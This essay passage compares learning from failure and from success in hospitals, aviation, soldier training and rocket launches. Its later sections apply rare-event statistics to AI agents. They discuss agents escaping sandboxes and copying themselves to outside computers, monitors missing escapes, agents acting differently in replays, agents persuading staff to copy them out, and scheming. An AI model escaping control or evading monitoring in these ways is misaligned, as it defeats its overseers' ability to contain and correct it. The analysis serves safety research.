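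Arrests were falling elsewhere as well. ihub's *Reducing cardiac arrests for people at risk of deterioration in hospital care*, an account of Scotland's national programme, reports a 27 percent fall across 16 hospitals between March 2013 and March 2019. McGregor's figures allow a rough comparison with the rest of his hospital. The unit had 26 percent of the hospital's arrests in the baseline period and 11 percent afterwards, so for every 100 arrests elsewhere in the hospital, it went from about 35 to about 12, a drop of 65 percent. Its own rate dropped by 74 percent. If it treated about as many patients a month in both periods, arrests in the rest of the hospital must have fallen by roughly a quarter. The unit improved more than the rest of the hospital, so the general trend cannot explain all of its improvement, though luck might explain some of it.

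Before-and-after comparisons have a poor record on cardiac arrests. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* (Buist, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) describes studies of emergency teams that wards can call to a patient who is getting worse. Several single hospitals had found fewer arrests than in their own earlier figures, but the only randomised study had found no benefit. The evidence on early warning systems for children is similar. *Validity and effectiveness of paediatric early warning systems*, a systematic review, includes two uncontrolled before-and-after studies that found fewer cardiac arrests of particular kinds and seven studies that found no change, one of them a high-quality randomised trial.

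### Praise and antibiotics

The other objective result comes from the intensive care unit of Birmingham Children's Hospital. Since 2014, staff there have been able to file an "excellence report" when a colleague does something well, and the colleague usually receives it within a day. *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Jones, Isaac and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to use these reports to cut antibiotic use, since needless doses help bacteria become resistant. From July to December 2017, the project team sent 554 reports praising staff for a model prescription or for giving a new antibiotic promptly. The team also held 76 short interviews to ask how staff had done it and what might help. Compared with the same months of 2016, antibiotic use fell 6.5 percent, from 2.15 to 2.01 doses per bed per day. Use of meropenem, a broad-spectrum drug that doctors try to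 save for serious infections, fell 17.6 percent.

Jones and colleagues were right to compare the same months of the year, because the mix of patients in children's intensive care changes with the seasons. But they had no second unit for comparison, and totals for two periods cannot show whether antibiotic use was already falling. It may well have been, since the health service required hospitals to cut their use every year. During the project the hospital also restricted another common antibiotic, piperacillin-tazobactam. That might have lowered the total, but it would be more likely to push doctors towards meropenem as a substitute, so the fall in meropenem use is more impressive than the fall in the total.

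Praise improved only some of what it targeted. Model prescriptions rose from 46 to 73 percent, but staff still gave 79 percent of new antibiotics within an hour of deciding to, and still recorded the time of that decision in only 47 percent of cases. Written daily reviews of antibiotics, which the team had not targeted, rose from 36 to 66 percent. Jones and colleagues suggest that praise works better the more of it each person gets, because about 30 people write prescriptions and each got a lot of praise, while about 300 record decision times. They also mention the Hawthorne effect, in which people work differently because they know they are being watched. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have needed to watch another group of staff just as closely without praising them.

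Using fewer antibiotics also doesn't necessarily reduce harm. The rate of hospital-acquired infections did not change, which Jones and colleagues reasonably take as a sign that the cut was safe. The hoped-for benefit is less antibiotic resistance, which the project was too short to measure.

The study is a better test of praise than of Hollnagel's argument. The team already knew what a good prescription looked like and rewarded people for writing one. A Safety-II investigator would have wanted to know how prescribers manage to write good ones on a difficult night, and the team came close to asking that only in the interviews.

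### Ten minutes in the afternoon

The Green Line, which Hollnagel helped to develop, is the tool in the review closest to his own argument. In *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles*, Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros (2022) followed its introduction at a 16-bed intensive care unit for newborns in Jönköping, Sweden. From October 2018, staff met for 5 to 10 minutes in the afternoon to discuss questions such as "How have we succeeded today?"

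The researchers sent staff the same questionnaire about safety culture four times between October 2018 and December 2020 and received 151 responses in all. Most of the answers did not change. Staff gave the statement "In my workplace, we learn from what works well" a median score of 4 out of 5 in all four surveys, including the one from the month the huddles began. One score fell, the median for "I point out when I think something is about to go wrong", which went from 5 in October 2019 to 4 in December 2020.

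That fall is weak evidence that the huddles did damage. One change among 11 statements may be chance, and the last survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. The lack of improvement is almost as hard to interpret. Wahl and colleagues had no comparison ward, only about half of the staff answered, and scores of 4 and 5 left little room to rise. They did not measure harm to the babies. The unit also planned daily huddles but cut them to two a week, then missed some of those.

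The interviews are more informative than the scores. Most of the staff liked the huddles but found it hard to describe things that had gone well. Birkeli and colleagues attributed this to staff taking for granted any situation they had already resolved. This is a serious practical problem for Safety-II, because the adaptations Hollnagel most wants to learn about are the ones people have stopped noticing. An outside observer might notice them, but that takes time. In two British studies in the review, researchers watched wards for between 60 and 104 hours before beginning their analysis.

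### Rereading root cause analyses

Safety-II takes less extra work when it is applied to investigations that hospitals already carry out. Anderson and colleagues (2020), whose study Birkeli and colleagues summarise, reread a large London hospital trust's root cause analyses of "never events", which are serious accidents that a hospital should always be able to prevent, such as an operation on the wrong part of the body. The researchers looked for misalignments, where the demands of the work did not match the means of meeting them, such as a ward without enough staff. They found 144, and just under half had no corrective action attached.

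Even the best report earned just over half the available marks. When staff had not followed a policy, the investigators rarely tried to find out why. When a check had failed, they usually added an item to the checklist instead of asking whether the checklist was any good.

The marks need some caution, since part of the scoring rewarded ideas from resilience engineering that the investigators had probably never set out to use. The 144 misalignments are harder to dismiss, because anyone who thought a problem like a staff shortage was worth acting on could have found them in the hospital's existing reports. Anderson and colleagues did not test whether acting on the roughly 70 neglected misalignments would have prevented another never event, and some may have been harmless.

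Verhagen and colleagues also suggest combining the two in the reverse order, with a hospital using its incidents to choose an urgent topic, such as medication before surgery, and then studying how staff normally handle it. That would limit the hours of observation, and it would suit cases like that of Leveson's nurse, who left out a drug because doing so had always been fine.

### Failure analysis by the same standard

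The evidence that failure analysis reduces harm in hospitals is not much better. In *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (2018), Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh defend incident reporting but concede that relatively few evaluations have shown convincing reductions in risk, harm, serious error or death, despite heavy investment in patient safety. They think investigators have learned plenty about why care is unsafe, but hospitals have found few reliable ways to turn that knowledge into lasting change, and much of the data has not been analysed.

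Advocates of Safety-II cite the lack of improvement under existing safety methods. ISQua's *Safety II*, an article from an international society for quality in health care, puts harm at around one patient in ten for 25 years, despite checklists and root cause analyses. But without a control group, a flat rate is as weak as a falling one as evidence of whether these methods work. Over that time, hospitals have taken on older and sicker patients and more complicated treatments, and researchers may have become better at detecting harm. Without root cause analyses, the rate might have risen or stayed the same.

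Carson-Stevens and colleagues' best evidence is the PINCER trial, in which pharmacists used computer records to find and correct medication errors in general practices. Practices randomly assigned to get the pharmacists did better, at an acceptable cost. No study of learning from success in Birkeli and colleagues' review has evidence this strong about patients. Still, PINCER tested pharmacists with software. It shows that people who study errors can design a remedy that works, but not that having an incident reporting system makes a hospital safer. Carson-Stevens and colleagues' other example is a Welsh organisation that analysed its reports of errors with anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent blood clots, and then had fewer complications and fewer delayed discharges. They mention no comparison group, so this example deserves the same doubts as Wishaw.

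The two approaches are also hard to separate in practice. Incident reports had already shown that a third of the hospital deaths in England linked to patient safety involved poor management of patients who were getting worse, the problem the Wishaw team took on. An admissions unit in Stirling, which had more cardiac arrests than any other ward in its hospital, set a similar target. In *Reducing cardiac arrests in the acute admissions unit*, Beckett, Inglis and colleagues list three initiatives there: analysis of adverse events, a structured response to declining patients, and better decisions about end-of-life care. Because the unit made all three changes at once, nobody could say how much of any improvement came from analysing failures.

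Carson-Stevens and colleagues object that Safety-II is impractical, because if hospitals cannot get through their incident reports, they will hardly manage the far larger number of episodes that went right. But a small random sample of those episodes will often be enough. Carson-Stevens and colleagues also think that leaving a patient's account of harm unread is disrespectful, so hospitals owe those patients an investigation even if it prevents nothing. They want health care leaders to look for lessons in unsafe, mediocre and excellent care at the same time.

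### Ordinary flights

Airlines routinely study ordinary flights. Observers sit in the cockpit during line operations safety audits, and flight-data monitoring software checks recorded speed, height and engine settings. The software flags any flight that crossed a preset limit, for example by approaching the runway too fast. Analysts can then look for patterns, such as an airport where many crews come in too high.

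In a *Right Flight* review of Hollnagel's book on Safety-I and Safety-II, Darby (2014) pointed out that many national authorities can barely investigate their accidents and asked how anyone could study non-events as well. Software partly addresses this worry because it can check data from every flight cheaply, though it finds only what someone has set it to detect.

Darby also writes that nobody disputes the steep fall in airline accident rates since the jet era began, and he credits Safety-I with huge success in reducing risk. Observation and flight-data monitoring may have contributed too. Nobody can say how much, because over the same decades airlines got more reliable engines, better simulators and alarms that warn crews of high ground, and investigators kept examining every serious crash. Leveson would give much of the credit to how engineers design aircraft. Comparing airlines that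 monitor their flights with those that don't would help little, since the ones that do tend to be larger and richer.

A randomised trial could settle the question in principle, but accidents are too rare for one to be practical. At the 2012 rate of one accident in 500,000 flights, researchers would need about 23 million flights with monitoring and 23 million without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the accident rate at the usual 5 percent significance level. That total is more flights than the world's airlines made in 2012. Few safety managers would expect one programme to halve the rate, and detecting a smaller reduction would take even more flights.

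Airlines therefore count events that are more common than accidents, as Continental did with unstable approaches. A drop in unstable approaches would be good evidence that crews had changed how they fly. To conclude that fewer passengers will die, an airline also has to know that unstable approaches lead to crashes, which it learns from accident investigations.

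## Do people and organisations learn more from failure or from success?

Hospitals and airlines use failure analysis and learning from success at the same time, so their records cannot show which one people learn more from. Psychologists have compared the two directly by giving people the same task and different reviews afterwards. Management researchers have studied the histories of organisations that do one thing many times, such as launching rockets, to see what followed their failures and successes.

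### Soldiers finding their way

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, studied 98 soldiers aged 18 to 20 in an elite unit of the Israel Defense Forces. In each exercise, a soldier memorised a route and then walked it alone, trying to reach about five points as fast as he could without opening a map. His score was based 45 percent on how many of the points he reached, 45 percent on his time, and 10 percent on how seldom he needed the map. Afterwards he spent about 15 minutes reviewing the exercise with a commander.

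The unit's commanders normally asked only about what had gone wrong. In one company they kept doing this, and in the other they also asked about the decisions behind what had gone well. The army would not allow a group that reviewed only successes, or a group with no reviews. The experiment therefore tests learning from success alongside failure, and provides no evidence about learning from success instead of failure.

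| Exercise after the reviews changed | Average score, failures only | Average score, failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

Both companies improved even though the routes got harder, but the company that reviewed both its successes and its failures gained 30 points, while the company that reviewed only its failures gained 17. The combined reviews took 14.6 minutes on average and the failure reviews 13.9, so the larger gain didn't come from spending much longer on reviews. Leveson worries that studying success takes time from better methods, but here it added less than a minute to the average review.

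The result is fragile, though. Ellis and Davidi report the difference in improvement as significant at the 5 percent level, but their test statistic gives a p-value of about 5.5 percent. The type of review accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in improvement, and the companies' average scores over the three exercises did not differ significantly. The company that reviewed both successes and failures also started 8 points behind, and a group that starts low often catches up on its own. Ellis and Davidi reply that it overtook the other company, but its 5-point lead is small when individual scores varied by 19 to 26 points around the average.

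The study also compared only two companies. The army had assigned soldiers to them at random, which helps, but each company had its own three commanders and trained in a different week, so any effect of those differences would look like an effect of the reviews. Davidi sat in on every review, knowing what she and Ellis hoped to find.

The more convincing finding is that soldiers named more causes for their successes once they reviewed successes as well as failures. Ellis and Davidi interviewed ten men from each company three times, asking each man to describe one success and one failure from that week and list the reasons. They then mapped and counted the causes. Before the reviews changed, soldiers named about seven causes for a failure and about four for a success. A week later, soldiers in the company that reviewed both named 7.3 causes for a success, while those in the other company still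 named 4.0. After the second company switched to combined reviews, its figure rose to 7.1.

People evidently explain their failures more readily than their successes, which fits the trouble Swedish nurses had in describing what had gone well. The soldiers got better at explaining their successes within a week, once someone asked them to. But after a week of listing reasons for their successes, they would naturally have more reasons ready for an interviewer, and a longer list isn't always more accurate. Ellis and Davidi had too few maps to test whether soldiers with richer maps navigated better.

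### Looking for mistakes in a success

In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Ellis, Mendel and Nir separated the effect of succeeding or failing at a task from the effect of reviewing correct actions or mistakes, which the soldiers' reviews had mixed together. Ellis, Carette and colleagues (2014) summarise the results in *Systematic reflection*. After succeeding or failing, participants reviewed their correct actions, their mistakes, both, or nothing. After a failure, every kind of review helped, and reviewing both correct actions and mistakes helped most. After a success, people improved most by reviewing only their mistakes.

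This counts against studying only what goes right, because in neither case did people do best by reviewing their correct actions alone. It also supports looking closely at successful attempts, which contain mistakes worth finding. Airlines already do something similar when an observer records errors on an uneventful flight. The imaginary release team could ask what worked in the release that deleted customers' files, and what nearly went wrong in a release that drew no complaints.

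Ellis and colleagues suggest that people who have just succeeded feel safe enough to talk about their errors, while people who have just failed need to be reminded of what they did well. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a possibility.

The evidence for debriefing in general is stronger than the evidence from either experiment for a particular kind of debrief. Across 46 samples with 2,136 people, individuals and teams that held debriefs performed about 25 percent better than those that did not, a fairly large effect (0.67 standard deviations). Because the comparison was with no debriefing, it doesn't settle what a debrief should cover.

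In 2019 the psychologists Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach reported that people learn less from failure than from success. A later review, *You Think Failure is Hard?*, gives two reasons: failure hurts people's pride, so they stop paying attention, and the information in it is harder to extract. For example, someone who answers a five-option question correctly knows the answer, while someone who gets it wrong has only ruled out one option.

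A published commentary argued that participants might simply have been sticking to their earlier answers. In *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure"*, the original researchers accept this explanation for some versions of the experiment but not for the first one. *Failure to Learn from Failure Is Mitigated* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the 2019 result with research in schools and workplaces, where failure can teach more than success.

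The soldiers' situation may help explain the disagreement. They could not ignore a failure, because a commander discussed it with them and they knew they might lose their place in the unit if they failed the final exam. Without that pressure, people may learn little from failure, just as the soldiers had learned little from their successes before anyone asked them about those successes.

### What rocket launches seem to show

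The Aerospace Corporation found from the records of more than 800 missions that rockets become more reliable as their builders gain experience with them. That experience includes both successes and failures. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, tried to separate their effects, using orbital launches by nine countries from 1957 to 2004. A summary of the paper in strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*, gives more than 4,600 launches and 426 failures, while a Winnipeg Agilist blog post, *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), gives 443 failures and 36 organisations. By either count, roughly one launch in eleven failed.

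Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the odds of an event depend on several quantities at once. In outline, their model looks like this:

log odds that the next launch fails = a + b × (remembered successes) + c × (remembered failures) + other factors

If c is negative, an organisation that has had more failures is less likely to fail next time. "Remembered" stands for a depreciation parameter, a fraction that reduces the weight of old experience as time passes. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stay constant, organisations keep about 70 percent of what they learned from failures after three years, and about 4 percent of what they learned from successes.

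University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that researchers concluded that organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. They found little "significant organizational learning from success", though they allowed that it might happen in other settings.

The Space Review describes how, after a wiring fault destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, the launch industry inspected its boosters, tested insulation and developed tools to protect the wires. Twelve years later, the same kind of fault caused another failure. This is roughly consistent with the model of slow forgetting, because if 89 percent of a lesson is retained each year, only about a quarter is left after 12 years.

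Desai's example is the space shuttle. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little about it. The next year, insulation broke off Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed, killing its seven crew members. Investigators then conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

Desai takes this as evidence that organisations search for solutions only after a failure. It is also a good argument for studying successes, because the Atlantis flight had already revealed the hazard. Madsen and Desai measured how much organisations learned from successes that they mostly did not investigate, which is the neglect Hollnagel complains about. So even if their finding is right, it doesn't show that studying successes would be useless. Desai recommends analysing near misses and small failures rather than waiting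 for large ones.

### Learning that isn't there

However, the finding may be wrong. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed that the standard way of separating the two kinds of learning can produce evidence of learning from failure in data that contain none.

Suppose a rocket company never learns anything. Before each launch, someone draws a card from a full pack, and a spade means the launch fails, so the chance of failure is always one in four. In the first 12 launches, spades come up on the third, ninth and twelfth.

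| Past failures | Launches | Past successes before each launch | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 0, 1, 2 | two successes, then a failure |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | five successes, then a failure |
| 2 | 10 to 12 | 7, 8, 9 | two successes, then a failure |

Each row ends with a failure because a failure is what moves the company to the next row. So among launches with the same number of past failures, the one that fails always has the most past successes behind it. Fitting an ordinary straight-line regression to these 12 launches gives:

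chance of failure = 0.04 + 0.21 × past successes − 0.73 × past failures

Taken literally, these estimates mean that each success makes the next launch 21 percentage points more likely to fail, and each failure makes it 73 points less likely to fail. A manager would conclude that success makes the company complacent and failure teaches it a lot, but the real chance of failure was one in four throughout. The failure term has to be negative to offset the success term, which keeps raising the predicted chance of failure as successes accumulate, while the actual rate stays level.

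The numbers in this example are absurdly large because there are only 12 launches, but the problem remains with more data. Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 random events, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. In the standard regression, each past failure appeared to reduce the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, a statistically significant result.

Bennett and Snyder identify a second problem, which affects the significance test. Chance events have a permanent effect on a running total of past failures, a property statisticians call a unit root. The usual test assumes that the effect of old events fades. When Bennett and Snyder repeated their simulation 1,000 times, the test gave false alarms in about half of the data sets or more, when it should do so in 5 percent.

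They then analysed real records of American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. They counted a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day, which happened in a little over 1 percent of cases. With the standard method, each earlier death at a hospital appeared to reduce the next patient's risk by 0.17 percentage points. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, which could not reflect any learning, the apparent reduction was 0.35 points, about twice as large.

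Their alternative was to look only at recent failures and leave out the count of successes. This avoids both problems, and it detected learning in simulated data that had learning built in, but not in the transplant records. After a patient died within a day, the next patient was about 70 percent more likely to die within a day, though the estimate is imprecise. Deaths further back in the previous ten transplants made no clear difference.

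The alternative can also miss some learning. Hospitals averaged one transplant every nine days, so ten transplants cover about three months, and a lesson that required new equipment or staff might take longer to have an effect. A hospital that was short of experienced surgeons for a few weeks might also have several deaths close together, which would hide any learning from the first death.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the launch study. Bennett and Snyder list it among the papers that used the standard method, but they did not rerun it, and they write that their results do not necessarily refute such studies. Madsen and Desai's depreciation parameter should reduce the unit root problem, because it gives older events less weight. It probably helps less with the first problem, since a failure still ends every run of successes. The bias also favours Madsen and Desai's conclusion,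 because it makes failures look instructive and successes look useless or harmful.

The launch study's estimates, including the 89 and 34 percent, come from the same kind of model, so it would be unwise to rely on them. A fairly easy check would be to keep the real launch dates, replace the outcomes with random ones at each organisation's average failure rate, and refit the model. If the random data gave similar estimates, the finding would be an artefact. The claim that organisations investigate failures harder than successes doesn't depend on the regression, and NASA's response to the two shuttle flights illustrates it.

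Results from other organisations are mixed. Bennett and Snyder cite a 2013 study of heart surgeons by Staats and Gino, who found that surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. The standard method tends to exaggerate learning from failure, so that bias is a less likely explanation for this result. In biotechnology, *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience in Drug Development* reports that past successes helped companies more than past failures did, and that only failures late in development helped at all. *Rising from Failure and Learning from Success* covers 1,792 radical ideas from 908 employees of a multinational company. Employees whose ideas had failed were more likely to propose another, while involving people with an earlier success improved the result of the next attempt.

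### What an AI organisation can take from this

In most of these studies, people repeated a task and quickly found out how each attempt had gone. A soldier knew the same day whether he had reached his points, and a launch team knew soon after lift-off whether the launch had succeeded. The release team sometimes gets feedback of this kind. If a new version deletes files, customers complain within days and the logs show what happened, but perhaps nobody notices if it gives slightly worse legal advice.

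Ellis and colleagues report that reflection is ineffective when people don't know how they performed. A team that counted the bad legal adviser as a successful release and reviewed what had gone well could reinforce the habits that let the fault through. It would do better to begin with steps whose results it can check, for instance by planting a known fault in a test version and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

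*Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, by Schulze, Barlow and Angus, says research has shown that organisations learn from failure when causes are fairly clear and failures are rare, but that this is less certain when causes are ambiguous and failures are common. Release work is often like the first situation. Research on training new models is closer to the second, since many experiments disappoint and it can be hard to tell why. Drug development is probably a better comparison for that research than rocketry, which would be a reason to pay more attention to the experiments that worked.

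These findings also concern people. Staff at an AI company may avoid examining a failure out of pride, or a success out of satisfaction, but an AI agent may retain nothing between runs unless someone saves the lesson or trains the model on it. The company must therefore choose which runs its agents learn from, and it can include uneventful ones from the start.

All of these studies measure learning by performance on a later attempt, so they offer little guidance on a failure that would make another attempt impossible.

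## What can a record without disaster say about a rare catastrophe?

However dangerous a system is, its record contains no irreversible catastrophe until one happens. How much risk a clean record can rule out depends mainly on how long the record is.

### The rule of three

Suppose the company behind the imaginary release team also runs its model as an agent. The outcome it fears most is that an agent copies itself to outside computers, where nobody can find it or switch it off. Call the chance of this in a single run p. If p is the same in every run and the runs are independent, the chance that one run passes without it is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs in a row do is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

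(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a million runs without a catastrophe put the upper bound on the catastrophe rate at about 3 per million, with 95% confidence. At a billion runs a year, a rate within that bound could still mean up to 3,000 catastrophes a year.

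The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. Drug regulators use the rule when a side effect never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, notes that it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The obvious alternative, dividing events by trials, is worse because it gives a rate of exactly zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) points out that this estimate is useless to anyone who wants to avoid the risk.

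Engineers who write flight software met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 copies running day and night would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They concluded that testing cannot demonstrate such reliability. Removing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem, because the last few bugs appear so rarely that finding one would take hundreds of thousands of years. Aviation engineers work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes that figure as an unmeasured target for the safety argument.

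An AI company can gather runs much faster than an aircraft maker can gather flights. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process every day. But most of the runs that lower the bound on the catastrophe rate involve real customers and real permissions. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the company needs three billion clean runs, and if the true rate were one in a billion, the catastrophe would have had a 95 percent chance of happening along the way. This is a reasonable way to learn whether a new drug causes headaches, but a poor way to learn about harm that nobody can undo.

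### Why AI records are weaker still

The derivation assumed that p is constant. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence about an AI system expires when the model, its tools or the documents it searches change. If the company replaced its model 100,000 runs ago, only the runs since then strictly count, and the bound rises to 30 per million. The older runs probably still provide some evidence, since the new model resembles the old one, but nobody knows how much.

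There is also reason to expect p to rise. Google DeepMind has published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) claiming that its models lack the abilities they would need to scheme against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the fundamental concern that the developer is working to add many of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state in advance which observed behaviour would make it invalid. A clean record from last year's weaker model, which had fewer permissions, reflects a different hazard from the one a more capable model poses.

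Runs are not independent either. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose the million runs were 1,000 batches, each with 1,000 copies of the agent doing the same job under the same conditions. If anything that makes one copy fail makes the whole batch fail, the company has only about 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 per thousand.

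Clustering occurs in real data. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving cars left autonomous mode on public roads in California. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent. Waymo appeared to be improving slightly when the events were treated as independent, but once the analysts allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. They could make that correction because they had hundreds of events, whereas clustering cannot be measured from a record with no catastrophes.

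Finally, a run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If an agent copied itself to a rented server, the copy might go unnoticed for months, and until someone found it, the run would be logged as ordinary operation.

### Waiting for the first catastrophe

Basic failure analysis does not help here because it begins after the event. If a catastrophe occurred once in ten billion runs, the company would wait ten years for it on average and would have replaced the model many times by then. One event would also provide little information about the rate. A single catastrophe in n runs is consistent with any rate from about 0.025/n to 5.6/n, a range of more than 200-fold. The event would be useful mainly for what its causes could teach, but an organisation that has suffered an irreversible loss may have no chance to act on them.

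Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, use this argument against Safety-II. They describe it as a form of "trial, error and correct", in which the error has to come first and may be fatal or catastrophic. In their view, Safety-II and resilience engineering assume that a system never strays so far that people cannot bring it back. Engineers can rebuild a collapsed bridge, but Ale and colleagues doubt that this makes a bridge with a significant chance of collapsing safe enough. The criticism is fair to the most trusting versions of Safety-II, and it applies equally to an organisation that relies on accident investigations, because both let the system run and learn from the result.

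Smaller failures differ from catastrophes because an organisation survives them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the evidence from a test that finds no harm with the evidence from one observed harm. In a red-team evaluation, people try to make a model misbehave. Suppose the testers try 520 prompts to find out whether a new model is as bad as the old one or twice as safe.

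If the old model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, a clean test favours the safer hypothesis by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. If the rate is once in 100,000, a clean test favours it by only 1.003 to 1, while a single harmful answer favours the worse hypothesis by nearly 2 to 1. A failure that testers can reproduce is much stronger evidence. If their procedure raises a false alarm only once in 100 tries, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the fault exists by 100, however rarely customers would run into it. For rare events, then, the company learns more by looking for failures that are steps towards the catastrophe but stop short of it than by adding more clean runs.

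### Counting precursors and replaying them

The figures here are invented, to show how the method works. Suppose an agent can copy itself to outside computers only after it has got out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it is supposed to work. Getting out is a precursor, and AI agents have done it in real cybersecurity tests. In a million runs, the company's monitors record 50 such escapes, and none of them escalates. The risk then has two factors:

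chance of catastrophe per run = chance of a precursor × chance that a precursor escalates

The first factor is 50 in a million, or 0.00005. For the second, the company has 50 precursors without an escalation, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/50, or 0.06. The product is 0.000003, again 3 per million. The number of precursors always cancels out because it is the numerator of the first factor and the denominator of the second, so counting precursors does not by itself lower the bound.

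The company can, however, produce more evidence about the second factor without waiting for more escapes. Its engineers use the log of an escape to restore the same state in a sealed copy of the system, with a simulated internet, and let the agent carry on. They run 3,000 of these replays, with variations, and none escalates. The bound on the second factor drops to 3/3,000, or 0.001, and the product drops to 5 per 100 million, which is 60 times lower than counting could reach.

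The first factor is itself an estimate, so a 95 percent bound on the second factor alone is not a 95 percent bound on the product. Multiplying stricter bounds on both, about 66 precursors per million runs and an escalation rate of about 0.0012, gives about 8 per 100 million runs.

The first factor comes from ordinary operation and the second from studying failures. Replays alone would not show the company how often its agents get into this situation, and monitoring alone would leave it with the figure of 3 per million. The monitoring also has to cover every run. A random sample of 50 releases was enough to show how common the reviewers' shortcut was, but a random sample of 10,000 runs has about a 60 percent chance of missing an escape that happens once in 20,000 runs.

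Researchers already use methods related to this one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to estimate a model's chance of giving a harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of it. The unsafe version gives harmful answers often, and the researchers can correct for the oversampling because the probability of a language model giving any particular answer can be calculated. They estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas plain sampling would need about 10,000 to find a single case. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing for agents, in which engineers inject faults, corrupt the agent's memory or plant targets it has no authority to touch.

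*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* instead uses tests that look uneventful. A prompt that fails to produce a harmful answer still has some small chance of producing one, and the researchers measure that chance for each of 1,000 prompts. They predict the highest chance among 100,000 prompts from how quickly it grows between the worst 1 percent and the worst 0.1 percent of those tested. Dutch engineers similarly infer extreme floods from more moderate water levels. The paper's forecasts were fairly accurate, though sensitive to the choice of test prompts. All these techniques apply to harms that someone can recognise in a single answer or run, and the rates they can estimate are far above those that matter for a catastrophe.

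Some safety managers skip the second factor and use a fixed ratio. H. W. Heinrich proposed last century that workplaces have 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People still call this a law, though *Quality indicators for ICU* points out that it was only an estimate. There is no reason to think that the ratio for falls and cuts holds for escaped AI agents.

### What the calculation assumes

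The bound of 5 per 100 million assumes that every path to the catastrophe passes through the known precursor, that the replays are representative of real escapes, and that the monitors catch the escapes. The first two are strong assumptions. If any of the three is wrong, the bound rises, usually by a lot.

| Situation | Bound on catastrophes per run |
|---|---|
| Everything holds | 5 per 100 million |
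| Monitors miss half of the escapes | 10 per 100 million |
| One escape in ten is of a kind that nobody replayed | about 2.3 per million |
| The agent behaves differently in replays | 3 per million |
| Some path avoids the sandbox escape | 3 per million |

Missing half of the escapes only doubles the bound, as long as the missed ones are no worse than the others. In the next row, 5 of the 50 escapes are of a kind that the engineers did not or could not replay. All five were harmless, but with so few cases the escalation rate could still be as high as 45 percent. Those five alone therefore add over 2 per million to the bound, and the 3,000 replays of the other kinds hardly affect it.

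Replaying each of the 50 escapes 60 times would give the engineers 3,000 replays of only 50 situations. If escalation depends on the situation rather than on luck within it, those replays provide little more evidence than 50 trials, and the bound on the second factor goes back to 0.06. Replays therefore have to vary whatever might matter, including the hour, the tools, the instructions and whether a human is watching. Even varied replays won't help if the agent can tell that it is in a replay and behaves differently because of it.

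The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. Replaying sandbox escapes gives no information about an agent that persuades an employee to copy it out. For paths like that, the company's only evidence is its million clean runs. Traditional safety cases require a full list of hazards before operation begins. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this infeasible for AI, because developers discover new abilities and risks only in tests that resemble deployment. Studying ordinary operation might reveal some of the unlisted paths, but no one can prove that it has revealed all of them.

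Even if every assumption holds, the result is not good enough, because a limit of 5 catastrophes per 100 million runs still allows 50 a year at a billion runs a year. To get that limit below one catastrophe a century, the company would need about 15 million representative replays without an escalation. Changing the system would be much better. Removing the agent's network access might make escapes 1,000 times rarer or prevent them altogether.

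### How a safe return misleads

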